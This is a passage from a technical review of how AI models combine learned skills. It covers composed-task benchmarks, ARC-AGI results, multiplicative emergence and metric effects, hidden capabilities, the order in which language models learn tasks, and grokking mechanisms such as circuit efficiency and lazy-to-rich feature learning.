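Newer models still lose accuracy when tasks are combined, but some of the loss has little to do with composition. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) uses only tasks that a model solved in all three attempts, which excludes most lucky answers. With ten such tasks in one prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. No task used the answer to another, so the loss came from handling several tasks at once. A small gap on chained tasks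 could have the same cause.

*CDR-Bench* (2026) tests models on data-cleaning recipes, which require several operations in order. Averaged over models and subject areas, the success score falls from 58.8% on single operations to 30.8% on whole recipes. However, even a model that combined operations perfectly would usually score lower on recipes than its average on single operations, because it must get every operation right. In one area, Claude 4.7 Opus scored 84%, 89% and 58% on the three single operations and 48% on the recipes. The reported gap is 29 points, but the product of the three scores is only 43%. For GPT-5.5, the product is 35% and the recipe score is 46%. If each recipe uses all three operations, neither model did worse than its single-operation scores predict.

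In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 354 mathematics problems, each with a list of intermediate goals. The models attempted every goal separately, and then the full problem without help, with the list of goals, and with both the goals and their answers. Each model reached every goal separately but never solved the full problem, even when given the intermediate answers, in 33–48% of the problems. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

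Those shares are not estimates for mathematics in general, because Wang and colleagues chose problems that a small model had failed although it could reach the separate goals. They also left the last step out of the separate tests because its answer would give away the solution. Some models may therefore have lacked a skill that only this step needed. Some lists of goals omitted a necessary step. On one problem they checked by hand, Qwen3-8B reached both goals in all eight attempts, but it failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts. Qwen3-8B's result looks like a true failure to combine skills, but it is much harder to say how many of the other failures are like it.

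*Composition Collapse* (2026) checks that a model can reliably recall the facts in a chain, then measures how often it fails to combine them. Among chains of equal depth, this failure rate, called the compositionality gap, varied by up to 66 percentage points depending on the structure of the task. A single overall figure for a model would hide most of that variation.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

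The ARC-AGI benchmarks instead give models tasks that they should not have seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer how one grid in each pair turns into the other and apply the same change to a new grid, which often means combining several rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning team in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. Commercial systems did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a task by repeatedly testing and revising its solutions.

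ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer its goal and plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the number people need. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games from a preview version, each with 8 to 10 levels that keep introducing new mechanics. A player may therefore have to combine a rule learned on an early level with another later on.

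Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after its release in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, put the best model at 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can see of its earlier moves. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare companies because the harness behind that score is the same for every model. The harness behind the 99.9% includes methods OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment.

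A 37-point gap between two runs of one model means that neither score measures the model alone. Better context management may help the model remember rules from earlier levels, and it cannot combine rules it has forgotten. The benchmark doesn't test each rule separately, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from remembering rules and how much from combining them. It also lacks *OMEGA*'s control over training data.

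### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate strong models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that, with the right harness, it can learn and combine the rules of unfamiliar games of this type. It is better evidence than a high score on SWE-bench Verified, where the answers were public. But the paper *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built static benchmarks become vulnerable once training data targets them. A new game can still resemble those that developers have practised on.

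High benchmark scores are also a poor guide to performance on problems just outside the test. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored above 90% on GSM8K, yet chaining two of its problems exposed weaknesses that those scores did not show. By contrast, the models in AgentCoMa's main comparison were almost perfect on MultiArith's two-step problems. AgentCoMa also tested the steps separately and found hardly any gap between accuracy on the steps and on the full problems, so these high scores did reflect an ability to combine two arithmetic steps.

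### What a standard score can predict

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including composed tasks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest scores on a separate set of hard competition problems, and they also solved more of the 354 test problems without help than the other models did. Across AgentCoMa's 16 main models, composed accuracy has a correlation of about 0.93 with the share of questions where a model gets both separate steps right. The results for the separate steps are therefore enough to rank the models roughly by composed accuracy.

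Much of that correlation comes from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Among the eight models that got both steps right at least 87% of the time, the correlation drops to about 0.45, although eight models are too few for a reliable figure. Their composed accuracy ranged from 56.7% to 73.3%. *Composition Collapse* likewise found that models with statistically indistinguishable knowledge of the separate facts differed sharply in how well they combined them. For tool use, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that high accuracy on single requests does not predict success on tasks with several dependent turns.

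Component scores can be even less useful for predicting which tasks a particular model can do. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 18 two-step tasks. Across these tasks, how often the model could do each step separately did not correlate with how often it could also do the whole task.

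## Why combined skills can appear suddenly

A model's ability to combine skills can rise from almost nothing to near perfection over a short stretch of training, even if it learned most of the separate skills long before. Part of the reason is that the chances of getting each skill right multiply. Suppose a correct answer needs three skills, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 90%. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting all three right rises from 12.5% to 73%. Researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness this explains, and about whether the model itself changes suddenly or only its score does.

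### Concept graphs

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied the question with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each image shows one object with three attributes: shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue). The model receives the three requested values as a code, so it does not have to interpret language.

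The three attributes allow eight combinations, which Okawa and colleagues call concept classes. They arrange these as the corners of a cube, the concept graph, where an edge joins two classes that differ in one attribute. The concept distance between two classes is the number of attributes in which they differ. In the main experiment, the model trained on 5,000 images from four classes: large red circles and the three classes one edge away. Three of the four held-out classes are at distance 1 from the nearest training class. Large blue triangles, for example, differ from large red triangles only in colour. Small blue triangles are at distance 2, because they share at most one attribute with any training class.

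After every epoch (one pass through the training images), the researchers generated 50 images for each class, and a separate classifier checked each attribute. An image counted as correct only if all three attributes were right. By epoch 4 the model could produce rough shapes and sizes, but until about epoch 10 it drew nearly everything in red, the colour of most training images. It learned to draw the held-out blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20, and small blue triangles only around epoch 40. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth attribute, the model again learned the classes in order of distance, up to distance 3.

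### The skill that arrives last

Colour was the last skill the model learned for small blue triangles. Suppose a model gets shape and size right 95% of the time but colour only 5% of the time. The average of the three is 65%, while their product is 4.5%. If colour then improves to 95%, the average rises to 95% and the product to 86%. Okawa and colleagues consider the average misleading because it suggests steady progress while the model still cannot produce the image.

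Colour's slow start must come from how the network learned colour, because multiplication does not explain it. Once shape and size are almost perfect, the product of the three accuracies is nearly the same as the accuracy for colour, so a jump in one is a jump in the other. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified mathematical models of layered networks, describes a model that learns even a single skill along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then rapidly, so a skill can appear suddenly without any composition.

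The amount of relevant data also matters. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images of one training class from 0 to 300. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start quickly learning how to change colour. It barely learned to change shape until the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. The model needed more examples for held-out combinations than for the training classes.

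Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to keep a model from learning a harmful concept without removing every example of it, as long as the number of examples stays below the threshold. Their results are a reason for caution, since ten images were enough for the model to learn one skill and the threshold for another was different.

A misleading selection of examples caused a failure that was harder to correct. In one training set, the large objects included circles and triangles, but the only small objects were triangles. When asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct this, and further training on small circles made the model forget other things, such as how to draw large blue triangles. The outcome also depended on details of the set-up that concept distance does not capture. Of four mirrored versions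 of the training sets, two produced the same error and two produced none.

Okawa and colleagues repeated the main experiment on 15,000 photographs of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. Accuracy again rose at distance 1 before distance 2, but one held-out class improved before the training classes did. The researchers attribute this exception to the data containing more women than men. The replication is only partial, because training was too short for every class to reach full accuracy and the classifier for smiling was right only 86% of the time.

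### A formula for the delay

Okawa and colleagues also describe a toy model of learning. At every training step, the network has a probability p of learning a given skill, and it never forgets a skill once learned. The chance that it has still not learned the skill after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If a composed task needs n skills and the network learns them independently, the chance that it has all of them is

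P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Training steps | 1 skill | 8 skills | 64 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.33 | below 0.001 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 120 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Steps to reach P = 0.9 | 45 | 85 | 125 |

At step 20, the network has probably learned any particular skill, but it almost certainly lacks at least one of the eight. To find how long it takes to reach a target probability P*, solve the formula for t:

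t* = log(1 − (P*)^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For large n, 1 − (P*)^(1/n) is close to −ln(P*)/n, so t* grows with the logarithm of n. Each eightfold increase in the number of skills adds only about 40 steps. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a model that trains long enough and learns many separate skills will gain an "explosion of capabilities".

The rise in the learning curve does not get faster as a task needs more skills. Their claim that learning becomes much sharper is true only of how the curve looks. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success takes about 43 steps for one skill, 58 for eight and 60 for 64. The flat stretch before the rise gets longer, reaching about 65 steps for 64 skills. A tester who checks only occasionally would therefore see no progress for a long time and then a large change.

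The formula also assumes that a network can combine skills as soon as it has them all. The language models that had learned both facts in a two-step question but still got it wrong are evidence against this as a general rule. These models would need more than the individual skills, so the combined ability would appear later than the formula predicts.

### Is the jump only in the metric?

Similar jumps appear when researchers compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models perform near chance below a critical scale and far better above it, and called this a phase transition. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

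Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, increases. They take the per-token loss to be (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative, which makes the probability of a correct token exp(−(N/c)^α). If an answer has L tokens, all of which must be right, and the errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ (probability that one token is correct)^L

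If three models get each digit right independently with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, their accuracy on five-digit answers is 3%, 17% and 59%, which looks like a sharp rise. The expected number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 3% has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 20 questions.

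Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For longer answers, accuracy rose abruptly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also found that two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. They then created a jump on purpose, using transformers that classified handwritten characters. These improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when credit was given only for several correct classifications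 in a row.

Schaeffer's formula and Okawa's both multiply the scores for the parts to get the score for the whole, so steady progress on the parts produces a delayed rise in the whole. A score that adds up the parts hides this delay. The disagreement is mostly about which score deserves more attention. For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues are right to prefer a metric that registers small improvements. But if someone needs a working program or a correct sum, a nearly correct one may be useless, in which case the all-or-nothing score measures a real difference. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that some abilities may truly appear abruptly.

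Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Performance began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks also still show discontinuities under other metrics. It criticises the emergence score in the BIG-Bench analysis because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

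*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that learned addition from different random starting points. On longer sums than those in training, the networks fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so they were not an artefact of a pass/fail threshold. The result is weaker evidence against the multiplication explanation, because the worst-token loss, like an all-or-nothing score, reflects the weakest part of the answer.

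Average loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns individual skills abruptly. *Position* describes a model by Michaud and colleagues in which a network either has a skill or lacks it, and some skills are much more common in the data than others. The network learns the skills at different times, and the many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. So although the metric critique explains how smooth progress can look sudden, a smooth average does not show that each skill improved smoothly.

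### When skills are not independent

Both formulas assume independence. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this assumption is false for the tokens of an answer, and it is also doubtful for skills. Okawa's model mixed up size and shape when the only small objects were triangles, and it forgot old combinations when it learned new ones. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that partly learned skills compete with one another in transformers that learn arithmetic, and that this competition makes the models more brittle when problems change.

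The independence assumption matters most for the logarithmic growth in learning time. With p = 0.05, a skill takes 20 steps on average. If a network learns skills independently and in parallel, it needs about 53 steps on average to learn eight and 93 to learn 64. If it can start each skill only after mastering the previous one, the averages rise to 160 and 1,280. Learning time then grows in proportion to the number of skills, and the predicted explosion of capabilities becomes far less likely. Skills that help one another could shorten the delay. In the extreme case, the network learns them all at the same moment, and a composed task takes no longer than a single skill.

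The assumption that the chance of learning a skill stays constant is also questionable. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small network learned three parity tasks (deciding whether a sum of bits is odd or even). Accuracy on the third task began to improve just after the first two reached perfect accuracy. According to the paper, the third task may have depended on the other two, or it may merely have taken longer to learn. Even in a model that treats the tasks as independent, a constant learning probability matched the third task's curve only for the first 2,000 steps. This is probably because the training signal for parity is weak at first and grows once the network gets near a solution.

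### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may be able to combine skills before the usual test shows it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out small blue ones. They varied the concept signal, which is how much an image changes when one attribute changes. For example, a greater contrast between red and blue gives colour a stronger signal, and the model learns colour faster.

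The attribute with the weaker signal appears later in the model's images. If size has the stronger signal, a request for a small blue circle at first produces something like a small red one. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation, because the model falls back on a class from its training. Later, the images quite suddenly start to turn blue. The researchers suspected that the model could already control size and colour separately at that point, but did not yet respond properly to the request.

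They tested this by saving copies of the model during training. With each copy, they either strengthened the component for "blue" inside the network or asked for a more intense blue than any in the training data, which they call overprompting. In five runs with different starting points, both methods reliably produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts worked only from about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never worked.

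The extra blue had no effect on earlier copies of the network, so it can't explain the result by itself. Something in the network must have changed at around 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that converts a request into an internal code and put it into earlier copies. In runs where ordinary requests eventually worked, this swap made them work from about the same point in training as the unusual prompts. The later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the request to an ability the network already had.

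Incomplete training descriptions lengthen the delay between a model gaining an ability and showing it in response to ordinary requests. In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the descriptions of red triangles, then asked for blue triangles, which had been held out of training. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. On CelebA, ordinary requests for women with hats, another held-out combination, did not work even after two million steps, but the researchers could obtain such images from about 500,000 steps by strengthening the right internal components.

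A sudden rise on an ordinary test may therefore mark the moment when a prompt begins to work, long after the model learned to combine the skills. Failing such a test is also only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The changes at 6,000 steps were abrupt inside the network too. Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, where other researchers have found gradual internal progress. However, most of their evidence comes from images with two or three simple attributes, and they acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or depend on relations between things.

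### The order of learning in language models

If composed abilities depend on separate skills, language models should learn the separate skills first. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), using nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, whose developers had published copies saved during pretraining. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composed ones. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", another is to capitalise a letter, and a composed task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first exceeded a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, on each task.

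The models learned the tasks in a similar order even when they had trained on different data. They learned copying early, then simple changes to text, then translation and factual knowledge, and finally harder reasoning. Across 45 pairs of models, including pairs with a tenth model, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was lowest at 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this agreement may come from the hardest tasks, because Liu and colleagues grouped all the tasks a model never learned at the end of its order.

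The result depends on how one defines learning. The average correlation fell to 0.53 when the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score on it. Liu and colleagues argue that this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score early without being able to do the task.

Models learned the composed task no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases (71%). They learned it before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. The 54 cases include ties, which are likely when researchers have only about 20 saved copies of each model to compare.

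When a model learns a composed task before its component tasks, this does not necessarily show that it can use a skill it has not learned. All three cases in which the composed task came before both components involved finding the first letter. The separate test of this skill used whole sentences, while the composed tasks used single words, so the separate test may have been harder. Some composed tasks also have shortcuts. For example, the last letter of a reversed word is the first letter of the original, so a model can answer without reversing the word.

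Liu and colleagues then tried to predict how accuracy on a composed task would develop during training without testing the model on that task. For each task, they averaged the network's internal activity on correctly answered prompts, then based the prediction on the learning curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions accounted for 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they based predictions only on simple tasks, the average error increased for every model, by 13.5 percentage points overall. Composed tasks seem to share something that cannot be seen in their components, whereas in the toy formula the components determine everything.

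The study measured the order in which skills were learned but not how suddenly they appeared. Its tasks required exact answers, so Schaeffer's objection applies to any jump in the curves. The results support the claim that components are usually learned first, but they cannot show whether a particular rise came from multiplication, a late skill or a prompt that had only just begun to work.

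## Grokking, or generalisation long after memorisation

In grokking, a neural network starts to answer new examples correctly only long after it has memorised its training examples. The word comes from a novel by Robert Heinlein, where it means to understand something completely. Most experiments use small arithmetic tables, which a network can either memorise or complete by finding a rule. The tables are simple enough for researchers to work out what rule a network has learned, and to detect it forming while test accuracy is still poor.

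### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill gaps in tables of equations such as a + b = c. The researchers mostly used arithmetic modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 90 + 10 = 3. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network could learn how numbers relate only from the equations. They trained it on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest, so the test was in-distribution.

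In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the 9,312 entries in the table for division modulo 97. The network reached near-perfect accuracy on those entries in fewer than 1,000 steps (updates of its weights). On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalisation before 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach near-perfect accuracy. With the researchers' usual batches of 512 examples, a million steps amount to about 110,000 passes through the training data.

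The delay grows quickly as the training data shrink. Power and colleagues measured this on a 14,400-entry table that combines pairs of rearrangements of five objects. When training contained 25–30% of the table, each percentage point removed increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. Memorisation time changed little. When training included a larger share of a table, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time.

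Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the network's error. On the rearrangement table, with a limit of 100,000 steps, weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other training methods. It is not essential, because the million-step division run generalised without it. Some rules were too hard for the network to find in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even when they made up 95% of the table.

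### An algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs. The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by adding angles, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

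For a modulus p, the network uses a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. At each frequency, the numbers a, b and c correspond to the angles A = 2πka/p, B = 2πkb/p and C = 2πkc/p. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert the inputs into cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
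3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, which equals cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. Add up the scores from all the frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The right answer is c = 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, step 1 gives cos A = −0.223, sin A = −0.975, cos B = −0.901 and sin B = −0.434. Step 2 then gives

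cos(A + B) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223

sin(A + B) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975

These are also the cosine and sine of the angle for c = 2, so the score for 2 is (−0.223)² + 0.975² = 1. Here are the scores for every possible answer at three frequencies:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
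| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but using several makes its lead much larger. This matters more for p = 113, where two wrong answers score 0.998 at any single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

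To check their account, they removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies considerably increased the loss (the error that training reduces). Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. Four more networks with different random starting points learned the same algorithm with other frequencies. Networks can also learn to add in other ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

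### Gradual progress beneath the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network relies more on the algorithm and less on memorised answers.

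| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches to the algorithm even for examples it has already memorised. Test loss hardly changes, because the memorised part of the network still interferes with answers to new problems. During cleanup, weight decay removes that part and test accuracy jumps, although the network had already learned how to add. Similarly, the diffusion models could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts worked, so the usual test missed that ability.

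Researchers can use these measures to explain a jump only in hindsight, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the change would come. They also needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network on one task.

### Circuit efficiency

It is not obvious why a network would replace a solution that already gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training with weight decay in effect minimises

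total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger weights can reduce the prediction loss by making the answers more confident, but they also increase the penalty. Moving weight from the memorising circuit to the general one achieves the same confidence at a lower penalty. For grokking to occur, the network must also learn the general circuit more slowly. In a simulation with two competing circuits, test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

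The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. Each additional example increases the weight needed to memorise the data, while the general circuit needs the same weight however many examples there are. Suppose each memorised answer needs one unit of weight and the general circuit needs 1,700. Memorising then needs less weight than the general circuit for 1,000 examples, but more for 4,000. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two need equal weight the critical dataset size.

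Varma and colleagues tested several predictions of their theory on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the number of examples grew, while networks that used the general algorithm did not. They also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. To test this, they trained networks on the whole addition table and then on part of it. Below a certain number of examples, test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero, and this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. They found ungrokking on other tasks too.

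Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory. Networks often forget an old task while learning a new one, but here the researchers only removed training examples. Another prediction has weaker support. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the theory allows, but does not require, a network to settle on a mixture of them and reach only middling test accuracy. Only about six of 200 runs clearly did so, one of them at 83%.

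Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, is itself slightly biased towards general solutions. Their theory also does not explain why general circuits take longer to learn.

### Late feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues found a counterexample to explanations of grokking that rely on weight decay (*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, 2023). They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the 529 pairs and no weight decay. The network grokked while the overall size of its weights increased.

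Their explanation concerns features, the quantities that a network computes from its input. A network can often fit its training data with very small changes to its weights. Its output f for an input x is then approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights, w for the current ones, and ∇f for how strongly the output responds to each weight. In this "lazy" regime, the features remain close to the random ones the network started with, and training only changes how it combines them. That may be enough to fit the training examples but not to handle new ones. Later, in the "rich" regime, the features themselves change to suit the task, and test loss falls.

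Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer. Increasing the constant lengthened the delay, and a small enough constant removed it. The same adjustment had the same effect on the transformer from Nanda's experiments and on a network that classified handwritten digits. This is strong evidence that slow feature learning can cause the delay, because the researchers controlled it directly.

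The explanation also predicts that grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. In one task, the answer is half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while one that learns its own features needs on the order of D. If D is 100, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constant factors. Between those amounts, the network can generalise only after its features have changed.

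The two explanations are compatible, since Varma's concerns which solution weight decay favours and Kumar's concerns why a network takes so long to reach it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow change of features that weight decay can trigger or speed up. But the size of the weights often changes along with other things, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) treats its causal role as still unclear.

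Researchers can also create or remove the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Position* attributes grokking to a poor starting point, which smaller initial weights can correct. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no layers or circuits to reorganise, so an explanation that depends on neural circuits cannot cover every case.

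### Parts that are useless on their own

A network can plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly without memorising its training data. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parity, in which the input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to find which k values matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. If the right positions are 4, 17 and 30, a network that has found only 4 and 17 still does no better than chance, because the value at position 30 flips the sign of the product half the time.

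Barak and colleagues gave the networks new examples at every step. For most types of network, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly. The networks did not seem to be searching at random for the right positions, although the pattern looked that way. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and this did not happen in a million trials. The time a network took also depended much more on its starting weights than on which examples it received.

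Their analysis shows that the training signal contains some information about the right positions from the beginning, and that training gradually amplifies it. For a simplified type of network, they proved that the error rate stays at 49% or higher for nearly all of the time before the network succeeds, even though it is making steady progress.

The same difficulty arises when a network must combine several operations in one circuit. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on random sequences that each contain a repeated stretch of symbols. To predict the symbols in the second occurrence, the network needs one component that records which symbol came before each position, and another that uses those records to find the right place in the first occurrence. Because the sequence is otherwise random, the records are useless without the second component. The network still learned both,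 and its loss fell abruptly.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that sudden learning may be inherent to composition. In their tentative account, rough versions of a circuit's components exist by chance at the start of training. If the circuit's strength is the product u × v of the strengths of two components, the training signal for u is proportional to v, and the signal for v to u. Both components therefore improve slowly at first, then faster as each makes the other more useful. In Okawa's formula, by contrast, the network learns each skill independently and at a constant rate.

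### What depends on small data and repetition

The delay between memorisation and generalisation depends on repeated training on limited data, but sudden improvement does not. Nanda and colleagues showed this by training networks to add five-digit numbers. When every training step used new random problems, pairs of numbers almost never repeated, and training and test loss fell together, still in several quick drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. When training repeated the same 700 problems, training loss fell long before test loss. They found the same contrast between new data and a fixed set of 512 examples on a repeated-sequence task.

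For modular addition, grokking occurred only within a limited range of data:

| Modulus | Share of pairs in training | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | about 840 | memorisation only; grokking with stronger weight decay |
| 113 | 10–20% | about 1,300–2,600 | memorisation only within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30–50% | about 3,800–6,400 | grokking |
| 113 | 60% or more | at least 7,700 | generalisation without delay |
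| 401 | 5–10% | about 8,000–16,000 | memorisation only |
| 401 | 20–30% | about 32,000–48,000 | generalisation without delay |

A network that only memorises may need more training time to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained on 12–16% of the pairs modulo 113, and some of their networks generalised after millions of epochs. Training time may also explain the result for modulus 53, which at first seems to contradict their theory. According to the theory, the strength of weight decay should not affect which solution is more efficient, but stronger decay could speed up a change that would otherwise take too long to observe.

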